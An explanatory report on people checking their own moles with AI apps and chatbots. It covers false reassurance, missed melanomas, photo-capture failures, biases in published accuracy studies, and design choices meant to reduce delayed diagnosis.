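# Checking moles with AI and no clinician: false reassurance, delayed melanoma diagnosis and the design choices meant to reduce them

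## What happens when people check their own moles with AI

People who check their moles with AI photograph a spot on their skin, usually with a phone, and use software to assess whether it could be cancer. The software, called a lesion classifier, returns a risk level or a likely diagnosis. A lesion is any distinct spot, mole or growth. Use is unsupervised when a layperson acts on the result without a clinician reviewing it first. The cancer of most concern is melanoma, which surgeons can almost always cure while it is thin but which often kills once it has reached distant organs.

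In a March 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy research organisation, 32 percent of adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year (Tanatarova, 2026, *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*). That figure covers all health questions, not only those about moles. *Cada vez más personas enseñan sus lunares a una IA* (de la Torre, 2026) reports that a growing number of people are showing their moles to an AI. It also includes a warning from the dermatologist Claudia Ancer that software can inform people but cannot replace an examination.

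### One person's path

A woman of 66 might photograph a dark patch on her calf with an app, read "low risk" and feel relieved. Eight months later the patch has grown, and she goes to a doctor, who removes it. A pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope and finds melanoma. This examination, called histopathology, is the reference standard for diagnosing the disease.

Every step of this process can lead to harm. The software judges only the spot she chose, so it will miss a melanoma on her back, where she cannot see it. A blurred or badly lit picture can hide the features that matter. The tool can also give a false negative, clearing a cancer, or a false positive, flagging a harmless lesion. According to Cochrane's evidence review *How accurate are smartphone applications ('apps') for detecting melanoma in adults?*, a missed melanoma can delay surgery and give the cancer time to spread,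 while a false alarm can bring anxiety, further tests and unnecessary surgery.

The last step is how she responds to the result. If she had booked an appointment despite being told "low risk", the false negative would have done her no harm. A wrong "low risk" result is therefore false reassurance only if it makes someone less likely to seek care, or slower to do so.

### Melanoma, and why thickness matters

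Melanoma starts in melanocytes, the cells that make the skin's pigment. It accounts for about 1 percent of skin cancers and over 80 percent of skin cancer deaths, according to the 2025 review *Melanoma Skin Cancer* by Caraviello, Nazzaro and colleagues. The National Cancer Institute estimates 112,000 new cases and 8,510 deaths in the United States in 2026 (*Statistics at a Glance*). In the most common type of melanoma, only about 30 percent of cases arise in connection with an existing mole, and the rest appear as new spots.

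Melanoma usually spreads sideways first, within the top layer of the skin, and at this point surgery alone cures most patients. Later it grows down into the deeper skin and can then spread to the rest of the body. Pathologists measure this depth as Breslow thickness, the distance in millimetres from the top of the granular layer, close to the skin's surface, to the deepest tumour cell. They can measure it only on removed tissue, so the woman with the patch on her calf cannot learn it from a photograph. The thickness that matters for her is the one on the day of surgery, eight months after the app cleared her.

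Patients are more likely to survive melanoma when the tumour is thin. *Melanoma Staging* (Gershenwald, Scolyer and colleagues, 2017), which used the international database behind the current staging system, found that 98 percent of patients with an unulcerated tumour under 0.8 mm had not died of melanoma ten years after diagnosis. This compares with 75 percent of those whose tumour was over 4 mm and ulcerated, meaning its surface had broken. The gap understates the effect of thickness, because the comparison left out patients with thicker tumours whose cancer had already reached the lymph nodes, and thick tumours spread there far more often. An older study cited in the paper found cancer in the nearest lymph nodes of 2 percent of patients with the thinnest tumours and 53 percent of those with the thickest, ulcerated ones.

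US statistics group patients by how far the cancer has spread when doctors find it:

| Extent at diagnosis | Share of US cases | Five-year relative survival |
|---|---|---|
| Localized (original site only) | 77% | 100% |
| Regional (nearby lymph nodes) | 10% | 76% |
| Distant (other parts of the body) | 5% | 34% |
| Unknown | 9% | 95.4% |

Relative survival compares patients with similar people who do not have the cancer, according to the American Cancer Society. The 100 percent for localized disease is an average over a group in which thin tumours are common, and it excludes deaths after five years. In a registry study of 144,447 Australians with melanomas up to 1 mm thick, summarised by MDedge, melanoma killed 5.6 percent of those with tumours under 0.8 mm and 11 percent of those with tumours of 0.8 to 1.0 mm within 20 years. However, Mancini, Toffolutti and colleagues (2026) estimated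 in *Trends in Survival and Cure Indicators* that practically all Italian patients with tumours up to 1 mm have a normal life expectancy. They used a statistical model fitted to patients under 75 with a median follow-up of ten years, so their estimate captures late deaths less well than the Australian count.

Treatment has also made delay somewhat less deadly. Among Italian men with tumours 2 to 4 mm thick who survived the first year after diagnosis, the chance of surviving four more years rose from 65.1 percent for those diagnosed in 2003–2007 to 82.4 percent for those diagnosed in 2013–2017. Mancini and colleagues credit new drugs, which Italy began to approve in 2013. Women with tumours over 4 mm thick saw no such gain.

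How much harm an eight-month delay does depends on the type of melanoma. Superficial spreading melanoma, about 70 percent of cases, is a flat or slightly raised patch with an irregular border and mixed colours, and tends to spread sideways for a long time before growing deeper. Lentigo maligna melanoma, about 10 percent, begins as a freckle-like spot on sun-damaged skin and may take years or decades to invade. Nodular melanoma, about 15 percent, grows downwards from the start. It usually appears as a brown, grey or black lump, and the pathology study *Regional Variations in Melanoma Histologic Characteristics* describes rapid vertical growth and greater thickness at diagnosis. A wrong "low risk" result is most dangerous for this type, because there is little time to correct it.

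Amelanotic melanoma has little or no pigment, so it does not look like a dark mole. The usual advice to the public is the ABCDE list, which covers asymmetry, an uneven border, uneven colour, a large diameter, and evolution over time. Caraviello and colleagues point out that doctors based the list on the sideways phase of growth, and that nodular and amelanotic melanomas commonly lack the first four signs. A person who uses those signs to choose which lesions to photograph may miss both types.

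Acral melanoma grows on the palms, the soles or under the nails, where it can look like a dark lengthwise streak. The acral lentiginous type makes up only about 2 percent of melanomas but is the most common type among people with darker skin. Doctors often find it late. *Anatomical site and histological subtype as determinants of Breslow thickness*, a surgical series from Johannesburg, found that acral lentiginous and nodular tumours were both thicker than superficial spreading ones. Late diagnosis may not fully explain the worse prognosis of acral lentiginous melanoma, since *A Narrative Review of the Evolution of Diagnostic Techniques and Treatment Strategies* cites evidence that the prognosis is worse even when the tumour is thin. AI classifiers may have particular trouble with acral sites. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported on a study in which the cancers an AI system missed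 were disproportionately acral. The researchers suspected that public training collections contain too few examples.

### From photograph to score to advice

The software receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Most purpose-built classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass this grid through many layers of small filters. Early layers respond to edges and changes of colour, and later layers respond to larger patterns. The network then outputs one score for each diagnosis on a fixed list. To train the network, a program feeds it photographs with known diagnoses, compares its scores with those diagnoses, and adjusts the filters slightly after each batch to reduce the error.

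It now takes little to build a skin cancer classifier. For *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (2026), the dermatologist Lynch took a network that Google published in 2015, already trained on everyday photographs, and retrained it for about twenty minutes on 68,011 skin images from a public archive. Lynch kept the 200 test lesions, and every other photograph of the same lesions or patients, out of the training set so that the network could not score well by recognising images from its training.

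The tool's designer decides how to turn the network's scores into advice. Suppose the network gives the patch on the woman's calf 0.92 for a harmless mole, 0.06 for melanoma and 0.02 for other cancers. A tool that displays the top diagnosis will show "mole", while one that refers anyone with a melanoma score above 0.05 will tell her to see a doctor.

For the same reason, a tool can misname a lesion and still send the user to the right place. In Lynch's test, the chatbot model GPT-6 Astra labelled 14 of 30 melanomas as basal cell carcinoma, a less dangerous skin cancer, but anyone given that label would still have reason to see a doctor. Lynch's network mislabelled 17 of the 30, 14 of them as harmless growths. A user who saw only that kind of label might well have stayed at home.

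Four terms describe how well such a tool performs and in what setting:

- Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the test flags.
- Specificity is the share of harmless lesions that the test clears.
- Prevalence is the share of checked lesions that really are melanoma (or cancer, where stated).
- The threshold is the score above which the tool tells the user to see a doctor.

Lowering the threshold for flagging a mole raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so the tool catches more cancers and also flags more harmless moles. Melanoma prevalence depends on who uses the tool and which lesions they choose. In the two studies that Cochrane reviewed, 18 and 35 percent of the lesions were melanomas, because doctors had already selected them for removal. The share is much lower among spots that people photograph at home.

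Another limit is that a network can only return diagnoses from a fixed list. In 2022, Practical Dermatology's *Apps To Detect Skin Cancer* described research in which algorithms were right 6 percent of the time on diagnoses absent from their training.

### Four kinds of tool

Some apps return a risk level. *A Mobile App Helped To Diagnose A Woman's Skin Cancer*, an undated article in the magazine Woman & Home, describes the levels SkinVision used at the time: "low risk" meant nothing concerning in the photo, "medium risk" meant watching the spot for changes, and "high risk" meant seeing a doctor at once. These apps do the most interpreting for the user, so someone wrongly told "low risk" has little reason to question the result.

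Other tools show matching conditions, often as a short list of names, and the user has to work out what the list implies. Someone who sees both "mole" and "melanoma" may settle on the more comforting one.

General chatbots accept a photograph along with whatever the user types, and answer in ordinary prose. They can consider how long a spot has been there, and the user can continue the conversation. Their makers did not design them mainly to assess skin. On Lynch's 200 lesions, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each named the right diagnosis for 42 percent, against 62 percent for the ten-year-old network. Both also classified a patient with a thin melanoma on the ear as needing no treatment or follow-up. Each lesion came with a dermoscopic image, taken through a lit magnifying lens that shows structures an ordinary photograph does not. The network relied mostly on these images, which people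 at home rarely have, so the comparison applies only partly to home use.

The remaining kind is a certified system, meaning software that a regulator has accepted as a medical device and that a health provider or insurer offers, sometimes with a route to an appointment. The kinds overlap. On its *Skin Cancer Melanoma Tracking App* page, SkinVision describes its app as a regulated medical device whose result is not a diagnosis, and says that partners cover the cost for some users. This is the company's own account, and it is evidence of how people get the app, not of its accuracy.

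Teledermatology can look much like an AI mole check on a phone screen, but it is not unsupervised use, because a dermatologist assesses the photograph remotely before the user acts.

### The case for and the case against

One argument for unsupervised use is access. Seeing a dermatologist may take months of waiting or hours of driving, while a phone is already at hand. KFF polling found that lower-income adults were more likely to name cost and access barriers as a reason for turning to AI or social media for health information. Cochrane's reviewers describe the hope that an instant assessment will get the right people to a clinician.

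AI can prompt some people to have a mole checked when they would otherwise do nothing. ZME Science reported on a woman who asked ChatGPT to read her palm and got advice to have a mole checked for acral melanoma. She had noticed the mole in 2020 but never thought it dangerous. When the story appeared, she was still waiting for an appointment and had no diagnosis. Doctors also make mistakes. In the Woman & Home account, Natalie Killian booked a visit after an app gave her a "medium risk" result, and the doctor found nothing to worry about. The app later prompted her to go back, but she ignored the message until the spot began to hurt. She was then diagnosed with skin cancer.

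These stories describe real benefits, but they are a poor sample of what happens to people who use the apps. Someone whom an app wrongly clears has no story to tell until the cancer becomes apparent, and may never connect it to the app's result.

Dermatologists object that users may not photograph the right spot. One, Fahrenbach, told Medical Xpress (2019) that patients often come in about one spot and that the skin check turns up others that need a closer look. An app depends on the user to notice those spots. After a test in which none of ten apps met the accuracy benchmarks, dermatologist Angela Lamb warned in ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) of both false reassurance and excessive worry. Veronica Rotemberg, who led the 2022 research, said apps with low specificity could also harm other patients by overloading dermatologists with harmless lesions.

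It is also uncertain how many deaths more checking would prevent, even with good tools. Germany offers most of its population a full-body skin examination every two years, and Caraviello and colleagues report no significant fall in melanoma deaths since the programme began. That evidence concerns people without symptoms, so it is less relevant to someone who has already found a changing spot.

Much of the disagreement is about what the user would have done without the tool. If the woman with the patch on her calf would have phoned her doctor that week, the wrong "low risk" result delayed her diagnosis by eight months. If she would have ignored the patch, a tool that flagged it would clearly have helped, and a wrong "low risk" result would have changed little at first. It could still have harmed her later if she remembered it when the patch began to grow and waited a bit longer as a result.

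## Choosing and photographing the mole

A classifier can only assess a lesion that someone has chosen and photographed well enough for the software to read. Most published accuracy figures leave out failures at both steps, because a melanoma that nobody photographs never enters a study and researchers usually drop the pictures that an app rejects.

### People choose the lesion that worries them

GPs and dermatologists in the Netherlands see choosing the wrong mole as one of the main risks of mole-checking apps. Sangers, Wakkee and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile health apps for skin cancer triage in the general population*, ran six focus groups with 17 GPs and 16 dermatologists. Although 31 of the 33 saw AI as an addition to skin cancer care, both professions thought that laypeople cannot accurately decide which lesions are suspicious. One dermatologist said the biggest problem was that nobody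 examines the entire skin, and GPs feared that a good result on one spot would give users false security about their health. The study collected opinions, so it cannot show how often people choose the wrong spot.

Data on where melanomas arise and who notices them support the concern. Among the 211 patients in *Delay in cutaneous melanoma diagnosis*, the back was the most common site (24.6 percent of melanomas), followed by the legs (23.2 percent). Only 41.7 percent of the patients said they had noticed the melanoma first. Family and friends had spotted roughly one in seven.

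Men are probably worse placed than women to find their own melanomas. Their tumours typically appear on the back and neck, while women's appear on the limbs and back, according to *The role of physical therapists in the early detection of skin melanoma*. *Skin check partner assistance for melanoma skin self-examination by at-risk patients* (Robinson, 2020) reports that women detect more than half of their melanomas themselves. *Prevention Works Best in Pairs* describes 52 married couples in which both partners had melanoma. In 45 of them, the wife had already had a melanoma removed and urged her husband to see a dermatologist, who then found his. Such couples are unusual, but their histories show a limit of apps, which could not have helped a husband who had no particular spot in mind.

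In *Comparing Melanoma Invasiveness in Dermatologist- versus Patient-Detected Lesions*, a study of one private clinic, the melanomas that the dermatologist found were less severe than those that patients found. They were also more often on the chest, back and legs, and less often on the face, neck and scalp. Most people can see their own legs and chest, so some patients must have looked at a melanoma without recognising it. Part of the difference in severity may arise because routine checks tend to pick up slow-growing tumours.

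Few people check their skin systematically. According to Robinson, 8 to 21 percent of the general public check any area of their skin in a given year. People who choose lesions to photograph mostly choose harmless ones. In *Direct-to-Patient Mobile Teledermoscopy*, patients took magnified pictures of lesions they had chosen themselves, and none of the lesions was cancer. The study was small, and 89 percent of the people invited never responded, so it is weak evidence of how often self-chosen lesions are malignant.

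A better classifier would not fix mistakes in choosing or photographing the mole. Even a correct "low risk" result for one harmless spot may lead users to think they have checked all their skin.

### Some lesions give no usable picture

The clearest evidence on failed photographs comes from a Dutch National Skin Cancer Day, where 125 visitors pointed out 199 lesions for SkinVision's app to assess. *Poor agreement between the automated risk assessment of a smartphone application* (Chung, van der Sande and colleagues, 2019) reports that the app could not analyse 90 of the lesions (45 percent). Dermatologists who examined the visitors diagnosed nine of those 90 as basal cell carcinoma and one as lentigo maligna, the early stage of lentigo maligna melanoma. The diagnoses were not confirmed by histopathology.

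In *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults*, a review of nine studies, Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues (2020) note that researchers took the pictures and tried up to five times per lesion, so the failures were not due to inexperienced photographers. The app has since gone through several versions. The failure rate ranged from 1.6 percent to 45 percent in the studies that reported it, with the highest rate at the Dutch event.

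Even under controlled conditions, the studies in the review had trouble getting clear images of large lesions, ulcerated tumours, and lesions in skin folds or on mottled or tanned skin. Large, ulcerated lesions include some of the most dangerous melanomas. *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home* reports a pilot study of 50 patients, 44 percent of whom managed the app alone. Neither the patient nor the researcher could scan four of the lesions. Two were on or around the ear under hair, and two had no pigment, so the algorithm could not tell them from normal skin. The app could fail to scan an amelanotic melanoma for the same reason.

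Developers know about these limits and often write them into the instructions. After researchers at Ghent University Hospital published a test of SkinVision's app, the company objected in its *Response to media coverage about the study by UZ Gent* that they had included skin heavily covered in hair, for which the app is unsuitable. That is a reasonable complaint about a test of the algorithm, but a weaker defence of a product for home use, because a person with a worrying spot on the scalp may well photograph it anyway.

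### Home photographs differ from training photographs

Developers train a network on the pictures they can get, and many of those come from clinics. Lynch had tens of thousands of archive images to train on, many of them dermoscopic. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, trained their models on a public set of only 2,298 phone photographs from Brazil. They warn that lighting, hair and the type of dermatoscope can become shortcuts, features that a network relies on because they happen to occur with cancer in the training pictures, although they have nothing to do with the disease.

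Kränke, Efferl and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of a Smartphone-Based Neural Network Application*, ran the SkinScreener algorithm on 1,428 photographs taken by the app's users and compared its ratings with the majority view of three dermatologists who looked at the same images. Sensitivity for suspicious lesions was 76.9 percent and specificity 80.9 percent. An earlier study of the app in a clinic had found 96.4 and 94.85 percent. The gap evidently remained even though the developers had already included users' photographs in the training data.

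Photo quality cannot explain the whole drop, because the two studies also differed in their lesions and in how they established the right answer. The 1,428 images were also not a fair sample of what users send in, because the researchers removed 139 photographs that did not meet their criteria. The criteria excluded blurred images, lesions under hair or in skin folds, lesions on or beside the ears and nails, and the two darkest skin types. The researchers concluded that laypeople can use such apps reliably, which is hard to reconcile with the app clearing nearly a quarter of the lesions that the dermatologists thought suspicious. One author worked for the manufacturer during the study.

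### The same lesion can get two answers

Comparing photographs of the same lesion avoids the problem of differences between patients. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, built networks that matched dermatologists on standard test images, then gave them several pictures of the same lesion from the same clinic visit. For 24 of 79 lesions (30 percent), the network flagged the lesion in one picture and cleared it in another. Some of the pictures differed in angle or magnification, but much smaller changes also affected the result. Rotating or flipping a single image, or altering its brightness or contrast, changed the answer for 16 of 101 lesions.

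On these clinic photographs, the network's confidence scores implied that it would be right 90.7 percent of the time, but it was right 77.2 percent of the time. A designer therefore cannot count on a low score to reveal a bad photograph. These were research networks, not products, but commercial software has shown the same weakness. In a 2015 German study that Freeman and colleagues reviewed, Maier and colleagues took at least three photographs of each lesion with the original SkinVision app. The app rated 13 of 195 lesions both high and low risk, and it gave another 18 a different risk level in each of three photographs. Maier and colleagues left all 31 out of their accuracy figures.

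Changing the phone can also change the software's label. Marsden, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, photographed suspicious lesions in four British hospital trusts with two iPhones and a Samsung, each with the same magnifying lens. The software, DERM, gave the same label on both iPhones for 73 percent of lesions, but on an iPhone and the Samsung for only 60 to 62 percent. A different label does not always change the advice, since "melanoma" and "squamous cell carcinoma" should both send the patient to a doctor. However, clinic staff using a fixed lens take far more uniform pictures than people at home.

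An anxious user can also keep retaking the photograph until they get the answer they want. Suppose each photograph of a melanoma has a 20 percent chance of coming back "low risk". If the chances were independent, a person who took three would see at least one "low risk" result 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.8³). Errors on the same lesion tend to recur, so the true figure would be lower, but retaking the photograph would still raise the chance of false reassurance. A tool should keep the most worrying result for a lesion, even if a later photograph comes back "low risk".

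A second app is not a reliable check on the first, because apps can disagree about the same mole. *Study Compares Artificial Intelligence Smartphone Applications for Skin Cancer*, an HCPLive article, describes a study in which a medical student photographed 64 lesions with an iPhone and the researchers ran the photos through seven apps. All seven agreed on 9.4 percent of the lesions. One app rated 31 lesions suspicious, while another rated none suspicious. The study measured only agreement between the apps, so it does not show which app was right.

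Anyone approving or buying a tool can ask for a repeat-photo test of the current version. The plan for the Ghent trial, listed on MedPath, is a usable template. It called for repeat scans of the same lesions in different light, from different camera positions and with different smartphones, and for patients to try a scan themselves.

### What a designer can do

To reduce the chance of the user choosing the wrong mole, a tool can guide them through a full skin check before it opens the camera. The MEL-SELF pilot trial in Australia, described in *Perspectives and Experiences of Patient-Led Melanoma Surveillance Using Digital Technologies*, gave patients online videos on examining their skin and a phone-mounted dermatoscope. A checklist for home use could name the scalp, back, soles and nails, and ask the user to fetch a mirror or another person. The review *From diagnosis to intervention* suggests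 training partners to check hard-to-see areas. The MEL-SELF patients had already had melanoma and sent their pictures to a dermatologist, so they were probably more motivated than someone who opens an app once. Many casual users would skip a long checklist, so a short one that starts with the back may do more good.

Guided capture can help users take a better photograph by showing an outline in which to centre the lesion, warning about shadows and taking the picture when the image is sharp. The Dutch GPs in the focus groups asked for clear instructions, including on lighting, and for tests with users of different ages and skin types and with different physical disabilities.

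Some apps then automatically reject poor photographs that users take despite the guidance. SkinVision's app checks sharpness, centring and whether the lesion stands out from the skin, according to *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection*. Not every app has had such a check. In an undated article in Innovation Origins, a dermatologist who tried the Skinive app reported that it accepted a blurry photograph without a warning.

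A stricter check on photo quality makes the remaining answers more reliable but leaves more people without an answer. It can also make the app look more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 people each photograph a melanoma, and the app rejects 20 of the pictures and flags 72 of the other 80. A study that excludes the rejected pictures will report a sensitivity of 90 percent, although the app has told only 72 of the 100 people to see a doctor. If the app also refers the 20 people whose pictures it rejected, that number rises to 92. What the app does after rejecting a photograph can therefore matter more than a few percentage points of accuracy.

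### Why a failed photograph must never end in silence

At the Dutch event, a lesion the app could not read was almost as likely to be cancer as one it rated high risk. Dermatologists judged 10 of the 90 unreadable lesions, or 11 percent, to be cancers, including the lentigo maligna. Figures in the review by Freeman and colleagues imply that about 6 of the 45 high-risk lesions, or 13 percent, were malignant or premalignant, compared with about 3 in 64 of those rated medium or low risk. The numbers are small, but they give no reason to assume that a failed scan is unrelated to cancer risk.

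The user has no way of knowing this. A message such as "image could not be processed" sounds like a technical fault, and someone hoping for good news may close the app and not see a doctor. The app has not told them that the spot is harmless, but the outcome is the same as after a false "low risk" result.

The right next step depends on why the photograph failed:

| What went wrong | Will another photograph help? | What the tool should do |
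|---|---|---|
| Blur, poor light, lesion off centre | Usually | Explain what to change, allow two or three attempts, then refer |
| Hair, a skin fold, the ear, a nail | Rarely | Refer at once |
| Software cannot find the lesion, perhaps because it has little pigment | Rarely | Refer at once, and explain that pale lesions can be cancer |
| Photographs of one lesion give different risk levels | No | Act on the highest level |

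If the tool refers a user because it could not get a usable picture, the referral should make clear that the tool has not assessed the lesion and that the lack of a result is not evidence that the lesion is harmless. The same applies when the tool is not designed to assess that type of lesion. If the user gives up after a picture is rejected, the tool can send a reminder with the same advice.

Referring every failure at the Dutch event would have sent people to a doctor about 90 lesions to find ten cancers, and a tool that refuses 45 percent of lesions does little to sort them. Both are reasons to improve the camera guidance and to publish the refusal rate beside sensitivity and specificity.

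## How often the classifiers miss melanoma

The most recent test of mole-checking apps covered ten that were available to download in April 2026. Murad Alam of Northwestern University led the study, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 1 December. The researchers ran two photographs from each of 193 patients through the apps and compared the results with confirmed diagnoses, including 20 melanomas. They used benchmarks of 90 percent sensitivity for cancers and precancers combined and 80 percent specificity.

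Two apps reached 90 percent sensitivity and one reached the specificity benchmark, but none did both. *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи* (Гоменюк, 2026), an article on a Russian science news site, reports that sensitivity ranged from 42.2 to 96.4 percent and specificity from 0 to 80 percent. The least sensitive app therefore cleared more than half of the lesions that needed a doctor's attention. One app missed all 20 melanomas, as ABC News reported, and two caught all 20. Those two had a specificity of 15 percent or less, so each flagged at least 85 percent of the lesions it should have cleared.

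Software that flags nearly every lesion will catch nearly every melanoma. A tool that ignored the photograph and flagged 90 percent of lesions at random would have a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 10 percent. The two figures add up to 100 for any tool that guesses. The amount above 100, called Youden's index, measures how much better a tool does than guessing. The two apps that caught every melanoma had an index of at most 15 points, while an app that exactly met both benchmarks would have an index of 70.

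A sample of 20 melanomas is enough to identify a very bad app but too small to show that an app is good. An app that catches all 20 could, within the usual 95 percent confidence limits, have a true sensitivity of only 83 percent, which would mean missing one melanoma in six. The researchers also used a fixed set of photographs, so their results leave out the mistakes people make in choosing and photographing a mole at home. On the other hand, the harmless lesions probably looked more suspicious than the average mole, because doctors rarely confirm a diagnosis on a mole that does not worry them, so the apps might correctly classify a larger share of ordinary moles as harmless.

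The differences between apps matter more to a buyer than any average, because at least one app caught every melanoma and another caught none. Someone who recommends "a skin-checking app" without naming one could be recommending either.

### Earlier tests of apps

Tests over the previous decade found a similar spread. The 2018 Cochrane review covered four apps with automated analysis, which missed between 7 and 55 melanomas each. Their sensitivity ranged from 7 to 73 percent and their specificity from 37 to 94 percent. A fifth app sent the photograph to a dermatologist, who missed one melanoma and could not classify another six. That app had a sensitivity of 98 percent but a specificity of only 30 percent, meaning it failed to clear most of the harmless lesions.

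In 2022 a team at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York downloaded every skin cancer detection app it could find and tested them on melanoma. The apps were right 59 percent of the time on average, according to the center's *A Warning Against Using Phone Apps To Detect Skin Cancer*. That figure is accuracy, the share of all lesions that a tool gets right, and it is a poor guide to how many melanomas the apps missed. If one mole in 1,000 were a melanoma, an app that cleared every mole would be 99.9 percent accurate but miss every melanoma.

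Scores for a single app can also vary widely with the lesions in the test. Freeman and colleagues collected results for successive versions of SkinVision's app. These figures count only a "high risk" result as a flag:

| Version | Lesions tested | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 144 pigmented lesions, 26 of them melanomas | 73% | 83% |
| Original | 108 lesions with and without pigment, 35 of them cancers or precancers | 26% | 75% |
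| Revised | The same 144 | 88% | 79% |
| Revised | The same 108 | 71% | 56% |
| Revised, with questions to the patient | The same 108 | 80% | 78% |

The original app caught most melanomas among dark spots, the kind of lesion it was suited to. When the test included lesions without pigment, the app caught only about a quarter of the cancers and precancers, and it rated only one of the three melanomas in that group as high risk. Someone at home does not know which kind of lesion they have, so the lower figure is more relevant to them.

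In the last row of the table, adding answers to questions about the lesion's texture, colour, shape, size and symptoms raised both sensitivity and specificity. Moving the threshold raises one only by lowering the other, so the answers must have contained information that the photograph lacked. With only 35 cancers and precancers in the test, though, the true sensitivity could be from 63 to 92 percent.

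*Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App* (Jahn, Navarini and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2021 test of a later version of the same app at a hospital in Basel. The researchers photographed 1,204 pigmented lesions on 114 patients who had already had a melanoma or were at high risk of one. The app rated 224 of the lesions high risk, while dermatologists thought nine were suspicious. The researchers sent 61 lesions for histopathology, which found six melanomas. The app had flagged five and missed a superficial spreading melanoma 0.9 mm thick. That is a sensitivity of 83 percent, but with so few melanomas the true figure could be anywhere from 36 percent to nearly 100.

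The same paper also reports a sensitivity of 41 percent for the app, but that figure covers all lesions under some suspicion, not only melanomas. The researchers counted a lesion without histopathology as harmless only if a dermatologist and two other AI imaging systems had all cleared it. That left 75 lesions under some suspicion, and the app flagged 31 of them. Histopathology found only six melanomas, so most of the 44 lesions that the app "missed" were harmless ones that a dermatologist or another system had flagged. Taking 41 percent as the share of melanomas caught would understate how well the app detects melanoma.

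### Why published figures tend to be too high

A 2019 study reported that SkinVision's app had a sensitivity of 95.1 percent and a specificity of 78.3 percent. Freeman and colleagues criticized the study in detail and showed how its figures could mislead.

Of the 285 cancers and precancers in the study, 195 came from earlier clinic studies, in which experts had taken the photographs. The other 90 were melanomas in app users who had uploaded a histopathology report after the app rated the lesion high or moderate risk and a dermatologist rated it high risk. Nobody whose lesion the app had rated low risk could enter this group, so the app was bound to do well on it.

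Leaving those 90 out would change the result only a little. If the app got credit for all of them, it caught about 181 of the remaining 195, or 93 percent. The roughly 6,000 supposedly harmless lesions are a bigger problem, because a dermatologist had judged each from a single uploaded photograph, with no histopathology or follow-up. If 30 of them, one in 200, were melanomas that both the dermatologist and the app had cleared, the app would have caught 271 of 315 cancers and precancers, a sensitivity of 86 percent.

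The nine studies that Freeman and colleagues reviewed had weaknesses of the same sort, though not all of them flatter the apps:

| Weakness | How common in the nine studies | Effect on sensitivity | Effect on specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians choose the lesions | Five studies | Too high, because the melanomas already looked suspicious | Too low, because the harmless lesions did too |
| Researchers leave out lesions that are hard to diagnose | At least one study | Too high | Too high |
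| Researchers drop photographs that the app could not read | Six studies | Probably too high | Probably too high |
| Researchers rely on a doctor's opinion, with no histopathology or follow-up, for some or all lesions | Five studies | Probably too high, because missed melanomas can count as harmless | Little change |
| The person making the diagnosis may know the app's result | Unclear in five studies | Too high | Too high |

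Nearly every weakness in these studies inflates sensitivity, so their sensitivity figures are best read as upper limits. For example, Cochrane's reviewers report that in three of the four evaluations of automated apps, the researchers excluded photographs of at least one melanoma. SkinScreener's sensitivity was also lower on users' own photographs than in the clinic, which is consistent with this pattern.

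Specificity outside the clinic is less certain. Freeman and colleagues expected apps to do worse in the general population, where the range of skin conditions is wider, but results from Basel suggest ordinary moles may be easier to clear than those in clinic studies. The app's specificity was 60 percent on lesions sent to histopathology and 83 percent on the 1,129 that the dermatologist and both machines had cleared. A home user with an unremarkable mole may therefore get a false alarm less often than the clinic figures suggest, if the photograph is good.

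A sound test would enrol ordinary users and follow up everyone the app cleared. Not one of the nine studies did both.

### General chatbots

Researchers tested several generations of chatbots on skin photographs in 2026. The models change within months, so each score needs a date.

Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, took 102 clinic photographs, half of them of cancers. They compared ChatGPT, which then ran the older model GPT-4o, with three apps that cost between 5 and 10 dollars a week. Andrei, Nodiți-Cuc and colleagues (2026), in *From ABCD to AI*, gave 100 close-up photographs, again half of them malignant, to GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 in March 2026. The last column shows the margin over guessing, the points by which sensitivity and specificity together exceed 100:

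| Tool | Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Margin over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Shah and Agarwal, published January 2026 | 59% | 80% | 39 |
| Rash Detector | Same test | 33% | 82% | 16 |
| Skin Scanner Dermatology & Acne | Same test | 51% | 61% | 12 |
| Rash ID | Same test | 43% | 65% | 8 |
| Gemini 3 | Andrei and colleagues, March 2026 | 48% | 94% | 42 |
| Grok 4 | Same test | 52% | 82% | 34 |
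| GPT-5 | Same test | 48% | 82% | 30 |

The free chatbot did better than all three paid apps on the same photographs but still missed 21 of the 51 cancers. Rash ID was barely better than guessing. The two tests used different photographs, so the table does not show that GPT-5 was worse than the model before it.

The chatbots in the March test could tell cancers from harmless lesions better than their sensitivity of about 50 percent suggests. Andrei and colleagues calculated the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The three chatbots got between 0.75 and 0.80. Their sensitivity was low partly because they tended to answer "benign" unless a photograph looked clearly malignant. If they had been instructed to be more cautious, they might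 have caught more cancers but raised more false alarms.

Asking the chatbots how sure they were would not have helped much. Gemini 3's stated confidence averaged 85 percent when it cleared a cancer and 86 percent when it was right. For GPT-5 and Grok 4, stated confidence was about eight percentage points lower for wrong answers than for right ones, but someone checking a single mole could not see that gap.

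Asking a second chatbot would not have helped much either, because all three cleared the same 20 of the 50 cancers. If their errors had been unrelated, all three would have cleared only six or seven (0.52 × 0.52 × 0.48 × 50). Agreement between chatbots could therefore falsely reassure a user whose melanoma is of a kind that none of them recognises.

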